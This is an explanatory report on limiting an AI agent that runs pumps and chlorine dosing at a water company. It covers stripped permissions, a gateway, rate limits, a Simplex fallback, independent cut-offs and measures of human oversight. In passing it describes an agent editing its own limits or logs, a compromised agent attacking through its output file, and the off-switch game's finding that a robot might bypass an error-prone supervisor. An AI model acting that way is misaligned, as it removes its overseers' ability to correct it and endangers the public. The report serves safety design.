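In the new design, the agent runs on its own server outside the control network. A diode carries plant readings to a copy of the historian in the DMZ, where the agent reads them. Every five minutes, the agent leaves a file in the DMZ with up to 15 proposed settings, one for each of the 12 pumps and three chlorine targets. A gateway inside the control network, built from conventional software, opens a connection to the DMZ and collects the file. It rejects anything except those 15 settings in the expected format, asks an operator to approve chlorine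 changes at plants B and C, and writes the other settings to the controllers.

| Permission removed | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the level 3 server | An ordinary account on the agent's own server |
| Changing alarm limits | Engineers change them |
| Editing the list of settings it may write | The list is in the gateway, and two engineers must agree to any change |
| Removing the approval rule for chlorine at plant C | The gateway enforces the rule |
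| Editing or deleting logs | The gateway and firewall send logs to a store the agent cannot write to |
| Writing to 585 of the 600 settings | Nothing |
| Direct connections to the controllers | A file that the gateway collects |
| Changing chlorine alone at plant B | An operator approves each change |
| Advising on chlorine at plant D | A table of targets by water temperature |
| Reading live data inside the control network | The historian copy, about a minute old |
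| Reading technicians' notes | A yes-or-no field for each pump that is out of service |
| Connecting to any internet address | The model supplier's address only |
| One permanent password for every plant | The agent's own key, with five-minute tokens for one plant each |

The agent still runs the pumps at plants A, B and C on its own, sets chlorine on its own at plant A, and advises on the pumps at plant D. It is allowed to set chlorine at plant A because the plant has an independent cut-off, but the cut-off acts only on high chlorine. A company that strictly followed the guidance from ASD's ACSC would withdraw this permission too.

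The gateway is the weak point of the design, because it reads a file that a compromised agent could have written. A file of 15 numbers gives an attacker far fewer ways to exploit it than free text or a script would, but the company still has to keep the gateway's software up to date.

By the earlier calculation, the redesign reduces how often an overdose at plant B is expected to cause harm, from about once a year to 0.001 times a year. That is still ten times the company's target. The company cannot count the new approval step toward the remaining reduction, because the calculation already counts the operators once, for responding to the alarm.

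### How permissions creep back

A year later, the design may look very different after a series of changes, each made for a sensible reason. In March, the company adds a fifth pump at plant A. An engineer is unsure which setting the agent needs, so she gives it access to all 200 settings at that plant until she can find out. In June, the supplier needs a second internet address for a repair, and nobody closes it afterwards. In August, the token service fails during a heatwave, and the night shift extends the tokens' lifetime from five minutes to 30 days. In October, a contractor installs a maintenance agent and copies the first agent's key to it because registering a new one takes two weeks.

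ASD's ACSC recommends logging changes to privileges and auditing them regularly for drift. An auditor can do this by comparing what the company approved, what the equipment now allows and what the agent has used:

| | Approved | Allowed now | Used in the past 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings the agent can write | 15 | 210 | 16 |
| Internet addresses it can reach | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lifetime of a token | 5 minutes | 30 days | 30 days |
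| Programs using its key | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row shows 194 settings that the agent can write but has not used, and one new pump that needs proper approval. The second address can be removed. A stolen token now works for 8,640 times as long as the company intended. The copied key is the hardest to find because the register and the gateway both show a single agent. Only the logs show requests under one identity coming from two different servers.

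The auditor should take these figures from the firewall, the gateway and the log store, because the agent's own report of its permissions would be worthless if the agent were compromised. Some access will not appear in any configuration file, so the auditor should also try connections that the design forbids, such as writing to an alarm limit from the agent's server. CISA warns that even an ordinary network scan can knock old equipment offline. To limit this risk, the company can run the tests on a spare controller or during planned maintenance.

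Surplus permissions will come back after they are removed if the official route stays slow. The contractor copied a key because registration took two weeks, and will probably do it again unless the company can register an agent in a day. The engineer's temporary access could have had an expiry date from the start, so that it ended without anyone having to revoke it.

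## Limiting what the system can command

After the redesign, the water company's agent can write to 15 settings instead of 600. Three of them are chlorine targets. The gateway only checks that each target is a number in the expected format, so it would accept a dangerous target such as 9 milligrams per litre. The company therefore also needs limits on the commands themselves that hold whatever the agent outputs.

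Engineers already build such limits around people. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the infusion pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

Limits on what an AI system can command are still needed when the system has been trained to respect them. Many AI controllers in industry use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. According to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the standard methods do not guarantee that the program stays within operating limits during or after training. Some methods keep to a limit on average, but plants typically need it to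 hold at every moment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling system in which engineers trained the program to imitate existing control and then corrected its actions after it had chosen them. This reduced temperature violations much more than changing how the program was scored.

### Fixed ranges and rates of change

The simplest limit is a fixed range in the local controller. When a target falls outside the range, the controller can reject it and keep the old one, or it can "clamp" it to the nearest permitted value:

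applied target = max(lowest allowed, min(highest allowed, requested target))

Suppose the target is at its normal level of 1 milligram per litre and the highest allowed is 2. If the AI system requests 9, clamping sets the target to 2, which doubles the normal dose, while rejection leaves it at 1. Clamping is suitable for small overshoots, but a request for 9 is a sign that something is wrong, so the controller should reject it and alert the operators.

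The range also needs a lower limit, because too little chlorine is dangerous too. The local controller should enforce the range, so that it still applies if the gateway fails, and only a technician standing at the controller should be able to change it. The technician can test the range by requesting 2.1 and checking that the target does not move.

A fixed range does not prevent sudden jumps within it, so the controller should also limit the rate of change. Suppose chlorine is at 1.0 milligrams per litre, somebody has raised the upper limit by mistake, and the agent requests 4.0, the level at which the independent cut-offs act. If the controller lets chlorine rise by no more than 0.1 milligrams per litre a minute, it takes 30 minutes to reach 4.0. An alarm set at 1.5 sounds after 5 minutes, which leaves the operators 25 minutes to act. If they need 10 minutes to find the problem and 1 minute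 to stop the dosing pump, chlorine reaches 2.6 before they stop it. Without the rate limit, it could reach 4.0 before they have read the alarm.

(This assumes that the meter responds at once. If the water takes five minutes to flow from the dosing point to the meter, the alarm leaves only 20 minutes.)

A slower limit gives the operators more time but delays changes the plant needs, such as a higher dose when a storm washes dirt into the river.

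| Rate limit (mg/L per minute) | Time from 1.0 to 4.0 | Time left after the alarm at 1.5 | Time for a needed rise from 1.0 to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.1 | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.05 | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |

Decreases in chlorine need their own limit, because at 0.1 milligrams per litre a minute, the level would fall from 1.0 to 0.2 in only eight minutes. The controller must also measure the rate against its own clock. If an engineer instead allows a change of 0.1 per command, an agent that sends a command every second could raise chlorine by 6 milligrams per litre in a minute.

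### Checking against a second sensor

Limits on commands do not help when the measurement is wrong. If the agent correctly sets a chlorine target of 1 but the meter shows half the true value, the local controller will add chlorine until the meter shows 1, and the water will contain 2.

A second meter can reveal the error. The company could program the controller to hold the current dose and sound an alarm whenever the two meters differ by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre. Two meters cannot show which one is wrong, but with three the controller can use the middle value. CISA and its partners recommend using alternative sensors to bring a person into the decision when an AI system is changing control logic. They also want staff to learn to check AI output by other means, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

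Two meters of the same type on the same sampling pipe may fail together, for example if the pipe blocks, so a different kind of measurement, such as how much chlorine the plant uses, is a better check. Plant B treats 30,000 cubic metres of water a day. At the normal target of 1 milligram per litre, or 1 gram per cubic metre, it should use about 30 kilograms of chlorine a day, plus whatever reacts with dirt in the water. If the chlorine store is losing 60 kilograms a day and the water is no dirtier than usual, the plant is probably overdosing, even if the meters show a normal level.

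### A separate safety system

The independent cut-off at plants A, C and D is the last automatic safeguard against a chlorine overdose. Once it trips, the dosing pump has no power until a technician resets the cut-off, whatever dose the agent requests.

Conventional electronics should make this decision. CISA and its partners warn against using LLMs for OT safety decisions, partly because an LLM can invent plausible but false data. This doesn't rule out automation, since the cut-off is automatic too. Sharma and Pursiainen point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

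Stopping the dosing pump alone does not put the plant in a safe state, because the plant would then produce water without chlorine. The company needs a second safety function that closes the outlet valve if chlorine stays too low.

### The Simplex architecture

A cut-off acts once the process has crossed a limit, and it interrupts production. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is meant to take control earlier and keep the process running. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

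*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be complex and need not offer any guarantees, normally runs the process. A high-assurance controller is simpler, and its designers can show that it keeps the process stable and safe. A decision module chooses which of them is in control. At the water company, the agent would be the high-performance controller, and the old flow-based dosing, once engineers had verified it, would be the high-assurance controller. The system would work as follows:

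1. Engineers set the limits that the process must never cross, such as 4.0 milligrams of chlorine per litre.
2. They calculate the safe region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the process within those limits.
3. When the agent proposes a command, the decision module predicts the condition the command would lead to.
4. If that condition is inside the safe region, the command goes through. If not, the module rejects it and puts the simple controller in charge.
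5. Once the process is safe and stable again, the module can return control to the agent.

The safe region excludes conditions that are within the limits but from which the system can no longer avoid breaking them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. The decision module has to act earlier, while braking would still work.

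For chlorine, the calculation depends on the rate limit. Suppose the meter is five minutes downstream of the dosing point and the simple controller needs two minutes to bring the dose down. The dose could then keep rising for seven minutes after the water now at the meter was dosed. With a rate limit of 0.1 milligrams per litre per minute, it could rise by 0.7 in that time, so the module has to switch when the meter reads 3.3, not 4.0. Without a rate limit, the dose could rise from 1 to 20 in those seven minutes, and no meter reading would give enough warning.

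Sha would have the decision module reject any command from the agent that might make the process unstable and give the rest "the benefit of doubt", so the module does not have to judge whether a command is a good one. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and secondary software based on Boeing 747 control rules that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

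The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio and a cockpit warning sounded. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

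Because Simplex does not depend on how the complex controller works, engineers need not repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. This is a major advantage for the water company when its supplier replaces the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for AI controllers because it limits what they can do even if no one has fully verified them. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

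Simplex's guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the process, and no longer holds if the real plant differs significantly from the model. The agent's freedom is limited by the size of the region that engineers can prove safe. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to enlarge this region by switching between several simple controllers according to the situation. Their system for mobile robots stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, but a robot's steering is easier to model than the chemistry of river water.

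The fallback must also differ from the system it replaces, so a second copy of the agent would be a poor choice. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in engineering and operations, reports that in nuclear plants the main concern about shared failures in digital controls is software faults in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

### Reverting when performance falls

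An AI controller can stay within its safety limits and still perform worse than the system it replaced. CISA and its partners advise operators to set minimum levels of performance and safety, and to return to non-AI control if the AI falls below either.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) shows why the comparison must continue after installation. In a 90-day simulation, a learned controller ran an energy system for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for fixed rules. Over three days on the real system, it cost 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rules. It also deviated more on the measure of supply security, by 3.5 kelvin against 1.1. Three days is a short trial, but an operator who relied on the simulation would have expected the learned controller to cost less than the rules.

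The water company might return to flow-based dosing if the controllers reject three of the agent's commands in an hour, if no file arrives for 15 minutes, or if laboratory samples differ from the target by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre for a day. This switch should be automatic, but a person should decide when the agent resumes control, because otherwise the plant could switch back and forth every few minutes. Flow-based dosing should start from the current dose and adjust it gradually, unless that dose is dangerous.

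The same choice arises before installation. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a test with three outcomes: deploy the controller, keep conventional control for now, or reject the controller. It sets a strict standard for deployment because a wrong decision to deploy can cause safety violations, while waiting only means missing the savings the AI might have brought.

### Limits in real deployments

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that recommended how to cool data centres. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this worked. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded those in which it had low confidence.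 Software checked the chosen actions against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits. If the AI broke a limit, control moved smoothly to a neutral state, and operators could return to fixed rules at any time.

Google intentionally gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range. No public primary source confirms the method used, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this case as a success for reinforcement learning, although it is often cited as one. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) provides better evidence, reporting energy savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial sites.

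The first long test of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a site owned by the chemical company JSR at the time. Yokogawa (2022), the control-systems company that supplied the AI, reports that the AI ran a distillation column from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separates substances with similar boiling points, and conventional automation had failed to control two of its valves when the weather changed. Yokogawa trained the AI on a simulator and checked it against past and live data. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators then entered the AI's proposed valve settings by hand before the AI took control. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and staff could stop the AI and return to normal control. Several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether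 they should stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023).

The best-documented recent case of direct AI control is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several AI agents, which were introduced in three phases, control the removal of acid gases there. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, engineers used a simulator to test how the agents behaved near operating limits, and the plant's interlocks remained fully intact.

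| Deployment | Duration reported | Limits reported | Results reported | Who reported them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | About nine months | Two checks on each command, a narrowed operating range, return to fixed rules | Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% | Google and DeepMind |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | 35 days (840 hours), then routine use | Existing interlocks and emergency shutoff; liquid level within 5% of its target | Products met their standards; steam use later fell by 40% | Yokogawa and the plant's owners |
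| Fadhili gas plant | None given | Existing safety functions and interlocks | 10–15% less steam and amine (a chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5% less power | Yokogawa and Aramco |

All of these results came from the companies that built or used the systems, and the evaluation at Fadhili was still under way. None of the companies reported how often the safeguards blocked a command, which would be the most useful figure for judging the risk. A site could have the same savings whether its safeguards never acted or acted every day.

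Other recent announcements give even less detail. WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) describes a live trial at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi but reports only potential gains. Some companies don't give the AI direct control. At the German chemical company Evonik Oxeno, operators review the AI's recommendations before adjusting the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after operators received the AI dashboard. A company can therefore get some of the savings without giving the AI write access.

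### How the limits can fail

Commands that are safe individually can cause harm in sequence. Suppose each plant's controller lets the agent stop the pumps, because the tanks and the other plants can cover for one plant. To wait for cheaper electricity, the agent stops plant A at 1:00, plant B at 1:05 and plant C at 1:10. This leaves only plant D running and cuts the supply from 100,000 cubic metres a day to 10,000. Full tanks hold 50,000 cubic metres, so at average demand they would empty in about 13 hours. The controllers don't prevent this because each command is allowed and no controller can detect what the others have done.

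The rule against this has to be in the gateway, which handles the commands for all three plants. The gateway could allow only one plant to stop at a time and limit how many times each pump can start per hour. Engineers will not think of every harmful combination of commands. Simplex covers more of them because it checks the state a command would lead to, but only if the decision module's model includes all the plants.

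A limit that the AI can edit offers little protection, as the earlier calculation for plant B showed. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that high-risk systems cannot override. Sha's design likewise requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between the two. The company should therefore keep the simple controller and the switching software off the agent's server.

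A shared sensor can also weaken safeguards that look separate. Suppose the company saves money at plant A by connecting the local controller, the alarm and the cut-off to one chlorine meter. A fault in that meter would weaken all three. If it showed half the true value, the alarm would sound at 3 milligrams per litre instead of 1.5, and the cut-off would act at 8 instead of 4.

An intruder can also attack the safety system itself. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They gained access to the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers and tried to reprogram the controllers from there. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down the process, and the investigation uncovered the attack. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that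 allowed changes.

An AI agent that could reach such a workstation would have the same opportunity as the attackers behind Triton, which did not involve AI. If the attackers had avoided the fault, the plant could have kept running normally without protection, and the loss might have gone unnoticed until the safety system had to act. The water company should therefore keep the cut-off's programming tools off the network, remove the key after each change and regularly compare the installed program with a protected copy. A technician should also test the whole cut-off by giving its meter a sample with 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre and checking that the dosing pump stops.

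## Making human supervision effective

A command can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. In the hot summer described earlier, a chlorine target of 1 milligram per litre would satisfy the range, the rate limit and the cut-off at plant A, yet leave the most distant customers with almost no chlorine. A human supervisor has to notice that the target no longer suits the weather. Whether they do depends on when they see the command, how many other commands they must check and what they can find out about it.

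### Choosing what people do

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four modes of oversight, three of which appear in the ladder of access. The fourth is human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the rules for referring decisions to someone senior, and the AI system works only within them.

| Mode | What people do | When it fits | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
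| Fully automated | Take no routine part | The harm is small, or people are too slow and other safeguards contain it | Adjusting pump speeds within fixed limits |
| Human on the loop | Watch and can take over | Operations are steady and people have time to correct a mistake | Scheduling pumps while the tanks are full |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action | A mistake could do serious harm and the action can wait | Changing the chlorine target at plant B |
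| Human in command | Set goals, limits and priorities | A crisis forces choices that routine procedures cannot settle | Deciding which districts lose water in a drought |

The company can choose a mode for each type of command by asking how much harm a wrong one could do and how much time people have. If safeguards outside the agent keep the harm small, the agent can act alone. If the harm could be serious, people can approve each command when the plant can tolerate the delay, or watch the agent when they can notice and correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. A limit on the rate of change can give them more time. When people have too little time for either, a conventional safety function must provide protection, or the company should not give the agent that command.

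At plant B, operators who notice the alarm can close the outlet valve with more than an hour to spare, so monitoring would normally be fast enough. The company still requires approval, because the harm would be irreversible and a chlorine change can usually wait a few minutes. For robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams, Sharma and Pursiainen similarly recommend a person on the loop for routine inspection and a person in the loop when a decision affects safety or the continuity of service.

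They also expect operators to switch between modes as conditions change. The agent might act alone at plant A while the river is clear and need approval after a storm. This saves effort, but it brings the operators in when the water is hardest to treat and they have had little recent practice.

### What supervisors miss

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the fewer chances its operators have to practise, so they are least prepared for the rare failures in which they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which produce plans and explanations faster than people can review them. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and includes no new experiment.

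In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants fixed only 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of three tasks, even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 51% in the second round, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out.

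In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but an operator whose agent is right for weeks has much more time to become less careful.

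Skill at the underlying work helped more than experience with AI. Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it.

A better display may not be enough to make supervision effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people supervising a web-browsing agent. In one case, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, although the cart on the screen held two. The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors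 faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Experienced staff take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers used heuristics such as treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. An operator who approves a chlorine target because it is within the permitted range makes the same mistake.

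Other research suggests that experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on national security decisions, found that participants from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training can reduce it.

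The water company's operators are trained and would drink the water themselves, so they should do better than online workers. But none of these experiments took place in a control room, and even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the hidden defects (there were only seven of them). These results are compatible with HSE's assumption that an operator in a well-designed system fails on 1 demand in 10. But that figure applies to responding to a warning, and a plausible but wrong chlorine target doesn't set one off.

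Warnings also become less useful when there are too many. Sharma and Pursiainen caution that a continuous stream of alerts can make operators respond late or misread critical information. Suppose a dip in the power supply at plant B sets off 60 alarms, and an operator needs 20 seconds to read each one. If the last is a chlorine alarm, the operator would take about 20 minutes to reach it.

The evidence that supervisors lose their manual skills is weaker than the evidence that they miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that report declining skill and vigilance, but some of their evidence comes from self-reports or from people who used LLMs to write essays, a very different task from running a waterworks. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey about an AI collision-avoidance assistant, maritime professionals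 valued the support but worried about overreliance and loss of expertise. Their worry is reasonable, but a survey of attitudes cannot show how much skill people lose or how fast. The water company should assume some loss will occur and measure it.

### Two hundred requests an hour

Suppose the company responded to this evidence by making operators approve every request. The agent proposes 15 settings every five minutes, or 180 an hour, and we assume a separate maintenance agent adds another 20. At 30 seconds each, an hour's 200 requests would take 100 minutes to review, so one operator could not keep up. Two operators sharing the work would each have ten minutes an hour left for everything else at four plants.

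Reviewers who have to approve many AI actions start approving them without reading. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability. The paper also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who deliberately wear reviewers out.

The company could instead pre-approve the safest 90% of requests. These might be all pump changes within the controllers' limits, and chlorine changes that stay within 0.05 milligrams per litre of the last target an operator approved. That leaves 20 requests an hour, which an operator can review in 10 minutes at 30 seconds each. The gateway has to compare each chlorine change with the last approved target rather than the previous command. Otherwise, 12 steps of 0.05 milligrams per litre could raise the dose by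 0.6 milligrams per litre in an hour without anyone's approval.

Ten minutes is probably too optimistic, because the 20 remaining requests are the difficult ones. If each needs two minutes, they take 40 minutes of every hour. Limits outside the agent also have to keep the pre-approved requests safe, since even a rare error will recur among 4,320 requests a day.

Reviewing fewer actions can be safer than reviewing all of them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. At 200 requests an hour, this reviewer would reach the minimum in about 20 minutes. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, the figure fell to 42%. Turan assumed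 the reviewer's decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation supports the general pattern but not the exact percentages.

Pre-approval can weaken supervision when users write the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on each action as it came up blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. A second group, who wrote standing rules in advance, blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

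The standing rules rarely caused the failures directly. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. For a third group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, not far below the rate for people who had reviewed all 18 actions. So a filter can save people much of the work with little loss of safety, as long as it doesn't let dangerous actions through. At the water company, engineers should write the filter's rules and test them on past requests, because an operator would find this hard to do in the middle of a shift.

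The amount of review also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 200 requests an hour, that would be about 78 reviews for one and 59 for the other. A buyer who compares agents on accuracy alone would miss the difference in workload.

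### What a veto is worth

A supervisor who stops bad actions will also stop some good ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a way to weigh the harm prevented against the benefit lost, though its purpose was to study when an AI system would let people switch it off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either allows the action or stops it. An action that goes ahead is worth some amount to the person, which may be negative, and a stopped action is worth zero.

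Suppose an action gains 10 with a probability of 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise. Without supervision it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. With a supervisor, the value is:

value = 9 × (1 − share of good actions stopped) − 5 × (1 − share of bad actions stopped)

| Supervisor | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Average value of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4 |
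| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9 |
| Good | 60% | 5% | 6.55 |
| Poor | 20% | 30% | 2.3 |

The good supervisor adds 2.55 to the value of each action, about half of what a perfect one would add. The poor supervisor is worse than none. In this example, a veto is worth having only if the share of bad actions the supervisor stops is at least 1.8 times the share of good ones (9 ÷ 5). The participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve or reject each action did almost as well as the good supervisor in the table. Their rates would make each action worth about 6.45. However, they were judging consumer errands, and an operator's rates could be quite different.

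Even a good supervisor cannot make every action acceptable. If a bad action lost 500 instead of 50, the average result under the good supervisor would be a loss of 11.45, and the company would do better to switch the function off. The company would break even if a bad action lost about 214. This calculation leaves out the supervisor's wages and losses from delays, which would lower the break-even point.

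Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the chance that a person allows an action worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone person. With β at 10, the supervisor in our example would stop 99% of the bad actions and 27% of the good ones. The programmers, however, missed defects because nothing drew attention to them, and higher stakes would not have made the defects easier to see. The company should therefore plan with error rates it has measured.

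The paper's main result concerns a robot that wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because it learns from a refusal that the action was bad. If the person makes mistakes, the robot may do better by bypassing them. With the poor supervisor, it would get 2.3 by waiting and 4 by acting at once. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

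Later papers explore when such a system would defer:

- *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain about people's wishes would ask so often that it would be of little use.
- *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a rational AI system always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less informed one, although simply giving the person more information can sometimes backfire.
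- *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an error-prone person, the system must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone.

Current LLM agents are not built to reason in this way, so the company cannot rely on its agent to defer to anyone. The gateway should enforce refusals so that the agent cannot bypass them.

### What a supervisor needs

The 20 difficult requests take up 40 minutes of every hour, which the two operators cannot spare while they watch four plants, so the company needs either fewer requests or a third operator on each shift. Covering one extra post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If five salaries cost more than the agent saves on chlorine, the company should let conventional controls set the dose instead. Mitchell and colleagues also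 recommend enforced breaks and rotating staff between work with AI and work without it. The three operators could swap roles every two hours so that nobody spends a whole shift approving requests.

The supervisor needs information that does not come from the agent. When the agent requests a change to the chlorine target, the screen should show the reading from an independent meter, the latest laboratory sample, the water temperature, and the current and proposed targets. It should also list the agent's assumptions, such as how much chlorine the water will lose in the pipes. If an operator sees an assumed loss of 0.5 milligrams per litre beside a sample showing a loss of 0.9 in the hot summer, they have a fair chance of catching the mistake.

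For any change above 0.2 milligrams per litre, the company could have the operator enter their own target before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It reduces anchoring, the tendency to settle near the first number one sees, and leaves a record of how often the two targets differ. It would be too slow to use for every request.

A supervisor also needs the authority to refuse a request, correct it or isolate the agent without asking a manager. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service already has one mode that lets a person confirm an action and another that lets them change its details first. If nobody answers within five minutes, the gateway should treat silence as a refusal and keep the old setting. The company should not judge supervisors by how much money the agent saves, since each refusal would then count against them.

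Operators' authority is of little use if they have forgotten how to dose chlorine by hand. The company could run plants A, B and C without the agent for one day a month each, on a rota that includes every operator. It would lose about 3% of the agent's savings. Operators can't practise for rare events on ordinary days, so they should also rehearse storms, sensor faults and power cuts on a simulator, which Sharma and Pursiainen consider especially important for crises. The company can track skill by timing how long each operator takes to return a simulated plant to a safe dose and comparing the result with earlier years.

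### Testing with planted errors

Real errors are too rare for the company to measure whether supervision works, so it has to plant some. The gateway can insert a false request among the real ones and discard it whatever the operator decides, so it never reaches a controller. Some planted requests should be obvious, such as a target of 9 milligrams per litre. Others should be plausible, such as a normal target that does not suit the water temperature, or one based on a meter reading that has not changed for hours. The mix matters because the share of hidden defects that people fixed in the experiment with programmers ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

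A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often operators catch errors. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting two errors a week across the whole team would provide about 100 tests a year. The company also has to check how often operators refuse good requests, because the value of the veto depends on both rates.

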